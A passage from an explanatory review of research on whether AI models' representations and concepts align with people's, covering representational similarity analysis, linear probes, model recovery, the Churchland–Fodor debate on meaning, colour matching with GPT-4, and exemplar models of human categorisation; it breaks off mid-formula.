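One of their analyses compared the networks object by object, but it doesn't rule this out. The eight-class network did better than the 1,000-class network for 82% of objects, and on average in all ten groups they examined, such as living things and clothing. However, each object's score compares it with all the others. Only 205 of the 1,854 objects are in the group of living things, so about 89% of a gorilla's comparisons are with objects outside that group. The network could improve on these by separating living things from everything else more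 sharply, without ordering the animals any better. Correlations among the living things alone would show whether it also orders them better.

The eight-class network does more than discard detail. When Mehta and Bonner kept only the main directions of variation in a 1,000-class network, it still matched people less well than a coarsely trained network did. But the 1,000-class network may contain the same broad features and give them less weight. When they fitted weights to predict human brain responses, the advantage of coarse training disappeared. Training on eight classes then scored close to training on 1,000, and training on 32 scored the same. Coarse training may therefore have some of the same effect as a linear probe, by making the broad distinctions that people care about dominate the distances.

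### Can the analysis find the right model?

Fitting a probe brings its own difficulty, because it can make different models look alike. Avitan and Golan measured how serious this is with model recovery, which means simulating data from a known model and checking whether the analysis picks that model out. They used the 20 vision models that they had probed with THINGS:

1. Fit a matrix W for each model to 4.5 million human choices.
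2. Adjust each model's temperature until its simulated answers are as variable as people's.
3. Pick one of the fitted models and have it answer a new set of triplets, as if it were the participants.
4. Discard the fitted matrices, and fit all 20 models to these synthetic answers from scratch.
5. Test every model on triplets of images that it did not see during fitting, and record whether the one that produced the answers scores highest.

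For each dataset size, each of the 20 models generated the answers in 30 simulations, for a total of 600. Guessing would identify the true model 5% of the time.

| Triplets used for fitting | How often the true model scored highest |
|---|---|
| A few thousand | Less than 20% |
| 100,000 | Less than 50% |
| 4.2 million | Less than 80% |

A little algebra shows why more data cannot fully solve the problem. Suppose model B's vectors are a linear remix of model A's, so that x_B = M x_A for some invertible matrix M. If W fits model A to people's choices, then W M⁻¹ fits model B equally well, because

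(W M⁻¹) x_B = W M⁻¹ M x_A = W x_A

The two models now make the same prediction for every triplet, however different their original distances were. Real models are not exact recombinations of each other's features, but an unrestricted probe still removes much of what distinguishes them.

The true model can even lose to a rival on answers it produced, because it has to relearn W from a limited number of noisy answers. This happened most to models whose geometry had changed a lot when Avitan and Golan first fitted them to people. These models' synthetic answers were fairly human-like, so a rival that was closer to people from the start had less to learn. One version of CLIP won particularly often on other models' data. For four of the 20 models, more than one rival on average did better than the model on its own answers.

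Recovery did not improve when every model had the same number of adjustable weights, so differences in that number do not explain the errors. With 30 candidate models instead of 20, recovery levelled off near 70%. The analysis was also right only 73.7% of the time on the easier task of identifying whether the true model had learned from labels, unlabelled images or captioned images.

Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing the original vectors without a probe, but Avitan and Golan found a trade-off at every level of flexibility they tried. The flexibility that helped the models predict human choices also made them harder to tell apart. Neither extreme tests shared features well. A model that represents the same features as people could still score badly without a probe because it weights them differently, and a probe could give a high score to a model that normally relies on other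 features.

This weakens the case for ranking models by their scores after probing, as Muttenthaler and colleagues did, because a small lead is weak evidence of which model is most like people. Large differences are more informative, and so is a poor score even with an unrestricted probe.

### When similar representations guarantee similar function

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether similar representations imply that networks do the same thing. In *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025), Braun, Grant and Saxe prove that the two can come apart in a simple network with two layers. The network turns an input x into hidden vectors h = W₁x and then into an output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, and the output stays the same:

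(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The linear probing example represents a brown dog as (1, 2), a white cat as (1, 0) and a brown drill as (0, 2). The first number stands for being an animal and the second for being brown. If Q triples the first number and halves the second, the dog's cosine with the cat rises from 0.45 to 0.95, and its cosine with the drill falls from 0.89 to 0.32. The odd one out changes from the cat to the drill, but the network's output stays the same for every input because the next layer undoes the change.

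This freedom can be very large. Braun and colleagues adjusted a network that recognised handwritten digits until its hidden vectors for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave to any training image. Conversely, if only W₂ changes, the network produces different outputs from the same hidden vectors.

RSA does track function if something forces all networks with the same function to have the same similarities. In the two-layer case, one such constraint is to make

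‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

as small as possible, where X contains all the training inputs. This keeps both the hidden vectors and the output weights small, and the training data then determine the similarities completely. Braun and colleagues show that networks of this kind are also the ones least affected by random errors in their weights. Resistance to noisy inputs does not impose the constraint, and neither does good performance on new data. Ordinary training often favours small weights, which may be one reason why different networks end up with similar representations. But nobody can assume this for a particular pair of networks without checking.

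Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that representational similarity does guarantee functional similarity, though functional similarity does not require it. They count two representations Z₁ and Z₂ of an input X as similar if neither contains information about X that the other lacks:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

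Here I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about X for someone who already knows Z₁. If the correct answer to a task depends only on X, a representation that adds nothing about X also adds nothing about the answer. Both representations therefore support the task equally well.

To test this, the researchers compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They measured how well a simple map could reconstruct each layer's vectors from the other's, and how much accuracy remained when they connected one layer to the rest of the other network. As reconstruction became nearly perfect in both directions, the chance of keeping more than 95% of the accuracy approached 1. But many pairs kept that much accuracy despite poor reconstruction.

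The two papers use the same words for different things:

| | Braun and colleagues | Almudévar and Ortega |
|---|---|---|
| Similar representations | The same similarities between items | Each can be reconstructed from the other with a permitted kind of map |
| Same function | The same outputs | The same information for an ideal later stage to use |
| Conditions | Proof for two-layer linear networks, with examples from nonlinear ones | Near-perfect reconstruction both ways, and networks that always give an input the same vector |
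| Main tests | Small simulated networks | Image classifiers of matching types, with no transformers |

In the example of the dog, the cat and the drill, a linear map converts the old vectors into the new ones and back. If Almudévar and Ortega permitted all linear maps, they would therefore count the representations as identical, which is compatible with RSA showing a difference. They would not count a change in W₂ alone as a difference in function, because a later stage could still extract the same information.

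The guarantee offers little help with people, though. Researchers have only people's noisy judgments and cannot reconstruct from them everything a person represents about a picture. The agreement between models and people is also far from perfect. A guarantee that holds for one kind of input may also fail for another. Dujmović and colleagues' two networks both named the right category for photographs marked with a pixel, but only one could when the pixel was removed.

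### Symmetries and specialised neurons

Even two codes that differ only in how they are aligned can get different RSA results. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026), Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth give the example of four neurons that represent a direction between 0 and 360 degrees. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative.

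| Preferred directions | Responses to 0° | Responses to 90° | Similarity (dot product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

Either set of neurons is enough to recover any direction exactly, so both represent the same feature equally well. But the responses to 0 and 90 degrees are completely dissimilar in one set and moderately similar in the other. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the similarities stay the same only if turning the preferred directions amounts to rotating or reflecting the whole set of response vectors. They found the same effect in networks that encode images.

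This argument applies when no direction matters more to the task than any other. In that case, a low RSA score is weak evidence that two systems represent different features. But if upright objects matter more than tilted ones, the alignment of the neurons can affect performance, and a difference in similarity may reflect a real difference in function.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, show that RSA can also miss a difference in how specialised neurons are. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the neurons in some of them to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The RSA score between specialised and ordinary networks was 0.961, about the same as the score between ordinary networks (0.958). On a measure that compares how neurons respond across images, specialised and ordinary networks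 scored 0.502, while ordinary networks scored 0.958 against each other.

This is a serious problem for judging whether two networks have the same mechanism, but less so for judging whether they share features. Two networks can represent the same strokes and loops of a digit even if one spreads them over many neurons and the other has a specialised neuron for each. Average accuracy on strongly blurred digits was 28.2% for the networks with specialised neurons and 31.8% for those without, which hints at a small difference in features.

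### Tests that separate features

The most direct way to test for a confound is to change the suspected feature, such as the snow behind the wolf, and see whether the model's similarities change when people's do not. *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, a later summary of the case against RSA, calls for such experiments in place of further comparisons on existing photographs. But these experiments require a good guess about which feature to change, and a natural photograph contains many.

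Researchers can get around this by using controversial stimuli, which are images on which two models make different predictions. For an odd-one-out task, researchers could calculate both models' predictions for a large pool of triplets, keep only the triplets on which the models confidently disagree, and show them to people. Each answer then counts for or against one of the models.

Testing controversial triplets, on which two models disagree, can make it much easier to tell which model is better. Suppose two models disagree on 5% of random triplets, and people's choices match the better model on 60% of these and the other on 40%. A thousand random triplets would include about 50 disagreements, which people would split about 30 to 20. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. With a thousand controversial triplets, the split would be about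 600 to 400, which is almost impossible by chance. Avitan and Golan recommend choosing stimuli this way to make models easier to identify. But the test only shows which model predicts people's choices better, and both may still lack features that people use.

Researchers can use model metamers to test one model without comparing it with another. In colour vision, metamers are lights that contain different wavelengths but look the same to people. A model metamer is an input that gives a model almost the same vector as another input, although the two may look entirely different to people. To make one, researchers can start with random noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen layer responds as it does to a photograph of a wolf. VGG-16 takes in 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, but the layer that Mahner and colleagues studied has only 4,096. Many different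 images must therefore produce nearly the same vector.

Researchers then show the result to people. If they see only noise, the layer must be discarding something people need to recognise a wolf. A model that responded only to white backgrounds would clearly fail, because an empty field of snow would be a metamer of the wolf. If people do see a wolf, the layer has kept enough for them to recognise it. But it may also respond to details that people ignore, so a success is weaker evidence for shared features than a failure is against them.

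Model recovery is most useful before anyone collects human data. Researchers can simulate the planned experiment with their candidate models, the intended number of trials and a realistic amount of disagreement between people. If the analysis seldom identifies the model that generated the simulated data, they can still choose more informative images, add trials or restrict the probe. With Avitan and Golan's 20 models, such a simulation would have shown that 100,000 random triplets were too few. Good results in simulation do not guarantee that the real comparison will work, because the simulated data always come from one of the candidates, while all the candidates may be wrong about people.

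## Whether similarity relations fix what a concept refers to

A model's concepts may not refer to the same things as people's concepts, even if the model matches all of people's similarity judgments and shares the features behind them. Similarities relate concepts to each other, while reference relates a concept to something in the world, such as the colour red or the animals we call wolves.

### The permutation problem

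Suppose a spoon, a cloud and a sparrow are all equally unlike each other, so that each is at a distance of 1 from the other two. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the three names to the points, and all six give the same table of distances. The permutation problem here is that someone who has only the table can't tell which point is the sparrow.

It can also arise with many items. Computers often store a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue light. If we swap the red and green numbers of every colour, pure red (255, 0, 0) becomes pure green (0, 255, 0), but the Euclidean distance between any two colours stays the same. Two systems that differ only in this way would get a perfect RSA score.

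Uneven distances reduce the problem. If the distances between three items are 0.2, 0.7 and 1, only one of the six ways of assigning the names fits.

### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

In *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, the philosopher Paul Churchland argues that a concept is a position in the space of a neural network's possible activity, and that its content depends on its distances from the other concepts. He compares this space to a road map. A point on the map stands for a particular junction because of its distances from everything else there. Its coordinates on the paper don't matter, since the printer could have rotated the map. Likewise, two people have the same conceptual framework if the distances between their concepts are the same.

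In 1992, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to an earlier version of this view. They argued that we must know two spaces have the same dimensions before we can compare positions in them. If the dimensions stand for properties, such as size or danger, we need to know when two dimensions mean the same thing, but the theory was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

Laakso and Cottrell replied in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998), and at greater length in a 2000 paper, that we can ignore the dimensions and correlate only the distances, as RSA later did. Their experiments used small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of each sample's light at 12 wavelengths, in one of three numerical formats. Others received only the sample's number in a list, which was enough to work out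 the colour because the list was ordered by colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on.

Distances in the middle layers correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same input format and above 0.8 between networks with different formats for light. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 units in the middle layer correlated with each other at 0.93 on average, so the number of dimensions made little difference.

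This answers the objection that only spaces with the same dimensions are comparable, but it is weaker evidence that systems with different senses arrive at the same geometry, because two of the three formats for light were almost perfectly correlated before any training and the networks that used list numbers matched the others less well. In the second experiment, the correlation between networks that used light and those that used list numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training.

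Even a perfect correlation between these two kinds of network would not have shown that they represented the same thing, because one kind responded to light and the other to positions in a list. If someone moved a red sample to position 200, among the yellows, a network that used list numbers would probably classify it as yellow.

Fodor and Lepore (1999) make a related objection in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. A dimension of a neural space is the activity of one neuron, while a dimension of a semantic space is a property such as animacy. They see no reason to assume that similar patterns of neural activity have similar meanings. They also think Churchland now relies on causal links to the world to give the dimensions their meaning. They ask why, in that case, the concept of a dog shouldn't get its meaning directly from its causal link to dogs.

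One of their examples is less convincing. Two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore argue that the two concepts of a rock would match on the shared dimensions without being similar. But Laakso and Cottrell compare distances in the whole space. Believing that rocks are animate would change how far rocks are from animals and tools in that person's space, which would lower the correlation.

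Another philosopher, Evan Tiffany, objected that the comparison relied on labels, because Laakso and Cottrell had paired the points that came from the same colour sample. Churchland (2007), in *Neurosemantics*, concedes this but argues that the labels are unnecessary. Suppose two networks have learned to recognise the faces of four families, and the typical faces of the four families form the same irregular tetrahedron in both. We can line up the longest edges of the two tetrahedra, trying both directions, and rotate one until all the corners coincide, using its mirror image if necessary. Only one pairing of the corners will fit. A symmetrical shape would allow several, but Churchland considers perfect symmetry very unlikely in a trained network.

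This procedure matches one network to another, but it doesn't connect either to the world. Churchland imagines a map of ancient canals on Mars that happens to be identical to a map of the Los Angeles freeways. He holds that the two maps portray their subjects identically, even though one is about canals and the other about roads. So he and his critics agree that distances do not fix reference. They disagree about how much this matters, because Fodor and Lepore take a concept's content to be whatever it refers to, while Churchland takes it to be mainly how the concept portrays the world.

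### Matching words to pictures by structure alone

Churchland's procedure works only if the similarities among real concepts are irregular enough that just one pairing fits. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) tested whether they are, using 434 concepts that had both a text vector and an image vector. The text vectors reflected which words occur near each other, and the image vectors reflected which objects appear together in photographs. If each concept's similarities to all the others are alike in text and images, more accurate pairings of words with image concepts should fit better.

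Roads and Love sampled up to 10,000 pairings at every level of accuracy, measured the fit of each with RSA, and correlated accuracy with fit:

| Number of concepts | Correlation between accuracy and fit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

More concepts therefore make similarity structure a better guide, even though they also increase the number of possible pairings, which is already 3.6 million for ten concepts.

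A strong trend does not guarantee that the best-fitting pairing is the right one. Roads and Love also measured how rarely wrong pairings fit better than the right one. On their scale, 0 means that all wrong pairings fit better and 1 means that none do. For text and images, the average was 0.50 with 10 concepts and 0.945 with 59. Adding vectors based on sounds raised these figures to 0.61 and 0.954. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as a pear and an apple, reduced the fit by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts of different kinds, such as a pear and a violin.

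Roads and Love knew the right pairing and did not search for it, but others have since done so. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched ten classes of images to their names with up to 100% accuracy by checking every possible pairing. They also built an image classifier without labelled examples, and it was 51.1% accurate on a ten-category test.

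### Matching colours between people and language models

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, searched for the best pairing between people's colours and a language model's. They had ratings of how different 93 colours look from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with red-green colour blindness. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same colours from their written computer codes. The matching works like this:

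1. Put each group's average ratings in a table, scale them to run from 0 to 1, and hide the names of the colours.
2. Start with random weights Γ_ik, which express how strongly colour i in one table corresponds to colour k in the other.
3. Calculate the misfit, Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl, where D and D′ are the two tables. The misfit is small if, whenever i goes with k and j with l, the distance from i to j is close to the distance from k to l.
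4. Adjust the weights to reduce the misfit. Do this from 500 random starting points, and keep the result with the lowest misfit.
5. Reveal the names, and count how many colours have their largest weight on the same colour in the other table.

For example, suppose that people and a model both place red 0.2 from orange, orange 0.7 from green, and red 1 from green. The right pairing, which matches each colour with itself, has no misfit. If we instead match people's red with the model's orange and their orange with its red, the two distances to green are each off by 0.3, and the squared differences add up to 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. With 93 colours, there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, too many to check them all, so the search can miss the best one.

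Kawakita and colleagues also tested two standard colour spaces, RGB and LAB. RGB uses the red, green and blue numbers, and LAB is meant to reflect how different colours look to people. These are the results of matching each table to that of people with typical colour vision:

| Matched with | Ordinary correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
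| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% |

GPT-4's result is impressive because 85 of the 93 colours were matched to their counterparts without any labels. A version of GPT-4 that was given patches of colour instead of codes did almost as well. The result is also much harder to dismiss than a high RSA score, because a model that only separated warm colours from cool ones could get a high RSA score but could not distinguish one red from another.

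The failures are harder to interpret. LAB matched just four colours, although its correlation is only slightly lower than GPT-4's. When several pairings fit almost equally well, a small change in the distances can make a completely different one fit best, so a low matching rate can result from either a large or a small difference in structure. The pairings themselves are more informative, since GPT-3.5's errors were mostly between similar colours, while LAB's were not.

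The results for colour-blind people also show that a match in structure isn't necessary for shared reference. Their similarity judgements matched those of other people for only 7 of the 93 colours, and matched GPT-4's for only one. Yet a colour-blind person who asks for the red folder is presumably asking for the same folder as anyone else, because they learned the word from people who use it for red things. They mean the same colour even if they sometimes pick the wrong folder.

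### How much structure is shared

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* takes results like these as evidence that vectors from text, images, sounds and brain recordings all share an invariant semantic structure. It rejects the stronger claim that this structure represents the fundamental nature of reality, a view it attributes to Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. One of its arguments is that the English word "dragon" and its Portuguese equivalent have almost the same position relative to other words in their languages, close to "serpent" and "monster", although dragons don't exist. Concepts can therefore match in structure without referring to anything.

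Researchers also dispute how much structure is shared. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that images and text contain different information, so larger models will not remove the mismatch between them. In one example, the captions of two photographs both describe a small bird on a branch. The cosine similarity is 0.97 between the captions but −0.06 between the photographs.

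Across a large set of captioned photographs, similarities from an image model and a text model differed 3.3 times as much as those from two text models. This figure is weak evidence, because the same measure gave a ratio of 10.9 for two image models, DINOv3 and the image half of CLIP. The measure compares the sizes of cosines rather than their order, so two models can seem very different just because one tends to give higher values.

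The analogy test is more convincing. It used 15,455 analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK", with both words and pictures for each concept. The right answer was among the ten closest candidates more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every image model. Pictures of a country probably show little of what makes it a country. Matching by structure may still work for animals and tools, whose appearance is more informative, but these results give less reason to expect this for abstract concepts.

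### Links to perception and action

A rich, uneven similarity structure can largely determine which concept in one system corresponds to which in another. If we already know what one system's concepts refer to, we can make a good guess about the other's, and a few known links between the two improve that guess. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a study by Aho and colleagues in which a simulated learner had to match two new words with two new images. It compared their similarities to concepts it already knew, and was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and 90% with 83, compared with 50% for random guessing.

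But those known links have to come from something other than the similarities. People get many of them by seeing things, handling them and hearing others name them. A language model gets some indirectly, through text written by people who have done so. For instance, GPT-4's colour codes also determine what light a screen emits.

The links between concepts and what they refer to can fail while the similarities between the concepts stay intact. Suppose a robot uses a language model that rates the similarity of written colour codes just as people do, but its camera swaps red and green. The robot will pass any test of colour similarity that uses written codes, but it will bring the green cup when asked for the red one.

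## Testing how a model categorises and infers

People use the concept of a bird to decide whether a penguin is one, and to guess that a bird they have never seen lays eggs. Conceptual alignment requires a model to make such decisions and guesses as people do, so categorisation and inference test it more directly than similarity judgments can. A similarity score can't always stand in for these tests, because people sometimes put a thing in the category it resembles less. Medin and colleagues note that most theories of categorisation assume instead that people put a thing in a category because it is similar to their idea of that category.

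### Coins, pizzas and damaged birds

Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-Based Categorization and Fuzziness of Natural Categories*, describes and disputes the best-known examples of categorisation differing from judged similarity, which the psychologist Lance Rips published in 1989. Rips had people imagine a round object whose diameter was halfway between the largest US quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of. Each object he used fell between a category that varies little, such as quarters, and one that varies a lot, such as pizzas. Across the objects, people asked what the object was chose the more variable category 63% of the time. A second group, asked which category the object was more similar to, chose the less variable one 69% of the time. A third group judged typicality and was almost evenly split.

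The result may be fragile, since Smith and Sloman found in 1994 that it appeared only when people thought aloud while deciding. Hampton also points out that similarity could produce it. Suppose something counts as a member of a category once its similarity to an ideal member exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 for quarters and 0.3 for pizzas. An object with a similarity of 0.5 to a quarter and 0.4 to a pizza is more like the quarter but counts only as a pizza. Even on this account, a model needs human-like thresholds as well as human-like similarities to sort as people do, and a similarity score does not measure thresholds.

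Thresholds cannot explain the results of Rips's second experiment. People read about a birdlike creature that came to look like an insect. When hazardous chemicals had caused the change, they judged the creature more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. When the change was a normal part of the life cycle, they judged the young, birdlike form more similar to a bird but more likely to be an insect. Hampton doubts this experiment too, because participants often disagreed about the creatures, and each of them answered all the questions, which may have encouraged them to vary their answers. Participants also had no way to say that the chemicals had turned a bird into an insect.

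Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that theories, rather than similarity, hold concepts together. A doctor diagnoses the disease that best explains a patient's symptoms, and on their view people likewise put a thing in the category that best explains its features. If chemical damage made a bird look like an insect, the damage would explain its appearance, so its appearance would no longer be good evidence that it was an insect. If Murphy and Medin are right, a model with different beliefs about causes could categorise things differently from people even if it represented the same similarities.

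People do not always reason this way, though. In an earlier study, Hampton described an animal with two zebra parents that looked and behaved like a horse because of a special diet. Only a third of people said it was really a zebra. Hampton thinks parentage is one of many features people weigh when they judge how close something is to a category. But the more kinds of feature similarity can include, the harder it is to find a case that would refute the view that people categorise by similarity.

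### Inferring what looks don't reveal

*Categories and induction in young children* (Gelman and Markman, 1986) tested whether people's inferences follow categories or looks. Twenty students saw 20 sets of pictures, one of which showed a flamingo, a bat and a blackbird that looked more like the bat. They read that the flamingo's heart has only a right aortic arch and the bat's only a left one, and then said which one the blackbird's heart has. Across all the sets, students chose the property of the item from the same category 86% of the time. When other students rated how alike the pictures looked, from 1 to 7, the lookalikes averaged 5.49 and the pairs from the same category 2.46. A model that inferred properties from looks alone would therefore get most of them wrong.

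Four-year-olds answered similar questions about simpler properties. For example, they had to say whether a shark breathes underwater, like a tropical fish, or comes up for air, like a dolphin. The experimenter named each picture, calling the shark a fish. Guessing would give 50% correct answers.

| What the children decided | Answers that followed the category |
|---|---|
| A hidden property, when looks suggested the other answer | 68% |
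| The same, with related names such as "rabbit" and "bunny" | 63% |
| A hidden property, when looks and name agreed | 88% |
| A hidden property, with no information about other pictures | 53% |
| Which colour of dot to put on the picture | 57% |
| A property that depends on looks, such as weight | 49% |

Only the first three results were reliably above chance, so the children didn't already know the answers and weren't just matching identical names. They also relied less on the category when it was irrelevant, although a few still assumed that a large pearl weighs the same as a small one. Adults' ratings of how alike the pictures looked did not reliably predict how often the children followed the category in the main experiment.

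Children do not always infer in this way. In *When Looks Are Everything*, four- and five-year-olds learned categories of made-up animals and used these categories to sort the animals, but ignored them when inferring the animals' properties. Perhaps children could infer more from the familiar names in Gelman and Markman's study than from a newly learned category. The same child can sort by category and infer properties from looks, so a model's success at one task is weak evidence about how it will do on the other.

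Gelman and Markman's design would also suit a model that answers questions about pictures. Made-up properties would prevent it from recalling the answers, and leaving out the names would show how much it relies on them. Questions about weight would test whether it uses categories only where they are relevant.

### How well typicality predicts membership

In everyday life, how a thing looks may rarely conflict with its category. Hampton looked for such conflicts in data from McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978), in which 30 students decided whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture. They disagreed about intermediate ones, such as bookends, and often changed their answers in a second session. A sorting test therefore also needs a noise ceiling.

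Other people had rated how typical each item was of its category, and Hampton treated these ratings as a measure of similarity to an ideal member. Across 482 items, after a correction for differences between categories, typicality explained about 86% of the variation in how many people accepted an item. Some of this comes from easy cases, such as whether a car is an animal, but typicality still explained about 72% of the variation for the 324 items that between 5% and 95% of people accepted.

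For 36 items, the number of people who accepted them as category members clearly differed from what their typicality predicted. Fewer people than predicted accepted sea mammals as fish, and more accepted tomatoes and olives as fruits. Hampton found that an item's appearance contributed more to its typicality, and its underlying nature more to its membership. A model that matched people's typicality ratings would therefore sort most everyday items as people do, but it could misclassify a whale as a fish.

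### The generalized context model

Typicality ratings already refer to a category, whereas most scores for AI models use similarities between pairs of items. Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model links these similarities to sorting. It assumes that people remember examples of each category and compare a new item with all of them. The probability that they put item i in category J is

P(J | i) = b_J Σ_{j in J} s_ij / Σ_K b_K Σ_{k in K} s_ik

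Here s_ij is the similarity of i to the stored example j, and b_J is the bias towards answer J. If every category has a single example, this is the choice model for confusions. For items that are hard to tell apart, the similarity is

s_ij = exp(−c · d_ij²), with d_ij² = Σ_m w_m (x_im − x_jm)²

where x_im is the position of item i on dimension m, and c determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The attention weights w_m add up to 1. A larger weight stretches the space along its dimension, so that differences there matter more.

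Suppose two categories have one example each, and there is no bias. A new figure has the same angle as the first example but differs by two steps in size. It has the same size as the second example but differs by one step in angle. With c = 2 and equal weights, its similarities to the two examples are exp(−4) = 0.02 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so people should put it in the first category 5% of the time. If angle gets a weight of 0.9, the similarities become exp(−0.8) = 0.45 and exp(−1.8) = 0.17, and the prediction rises to 73%.

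Nosofsky (1989), in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, tested the model with 16 semicircles, each in one of four sizes with a line drawn at one of four angles. Thirty-seven people saw each figure for 150 milliseconds and tried to identify it, and Nosofsky used their confusions to make a map of the figures. Four other groups each learned to sort some of the figures into two categories by a different rule, then sorted the rest without feedback. For each group, Nosofsky kept the map fixed and estimated only c, the bias, and the weight on angle.

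| Rule for the categories | Weight on angle | Variance explained | With equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.10 | 99.4% | 97.0% |
| Angle | 0.98 | 99.6% | 86.4% |
| Small with a high angle or large with a low one, against the reverse | 0.80 | 95.2% | 83.1% |
| Angle, with one exception in each category | 0.81 | 98.4% | 85.0% |

Similarity with equal weights explains most of the variance, and fitting the weights explains between 72% and 97% of the remaining variance. For some figures, fitting the weights changes the predicted category. One unfamiliar figure had the right angle for the first category but closely resembled an example of the second. People put it in the first category 57% of the time. The model predicts 18% with equal weights and 56% with fitted weights.

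This is strong evidence that people can sort by similarity, but Nosofsky estimated the weights from the same sorting data they help to explain. People can easily be expected to attend to size when only size matters, but he had not expected them to favour angle so heavily under the last two rules. A model with the same map as humans could attend to something else and sort differently. The semicircles also had no causes or hidden properties for people to reason about, so the experiment doesn't bear on the cases Murphy and Medin had in mind. Nosofsky analysed only the 156 of 252 learners who sorted well enough.

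### Predicting how people sort rocks

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) replaced the human map with maps from AI models. Four vision-language models rated how similar the rocks looked in all 64,620 pairs of 360 photographs. Sanders and colleagues scaled these ratings into eight dimensions, and did the same with the distances between vectors from two image models. They then used each map in the generalized context model to predict how people who had learned ten types of igneous rock sorted 120 of the photographs. The simple version of the model weighted all eight dimensions equally, while the extended version used fitted weights and added five dimensions from ratings of the rocks.

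| Source of the map | Average correlation with human dimensions | Human sorting explained, simple version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Human ratings | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

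The more closely a model agreed with people on similarity, the better its map tended to predict how people sorted the rocks. In the simple version, the rank correlation is 0.83, though with only six models. The main exception is Qwen, which matched the human dimensions best but predicted sorting less well than GPT-4o and Llama 4. It matched them better than GPT-4o only because of one dimension, how red or green the rocks look, which may be of little use for telling these types apart.

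GPT-4o's ratings predicted human sorting better than human ratings did. Sanders and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ratings are less noisy, which is plausible because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But GPT-4o may also have recognised some of the rocks. People had been learning the correct types, so a map that separates those types will predict many of their answers whether or not it is human-like in other ways.

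In the extended version, the gap between GPT-4o and ResNet-50 shrinks from 34 points to 9. As with linear probes, fitting weights to human data makes models harder to tell apart. The models also did not sort the rocks themselves. Sanders and colleagues showed that a formula can use the models' similarities between rocks to predict how people sort them. This is better evidence that models and people share features than that their concepts align.

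### Category boundaries and typical members

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, looked for human categories in the vectors of more than 40 language models. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They grouped each model's vectors with k-means, an algorithm that keeps items close to the centre of their group. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the groups matched human categories at about 0.55 on average in each model's best layer. BERT-large scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

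The models matched human category boundaries much better than human typicality ratings. Shani and colleagues compared these ratings with the cosine similarity between a model's vectors for an item and its category, such as "robin" and "bird". The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text, such as Llama and Qwen. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less well than the models' input vectors did. This mismatch could matter for inference, because people generalise more readily from typical members of a category than from unusual ones.

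Shani and colleagues also argue that language models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. They score a set of categories C for items X by

L = I(X; C) + β · spread

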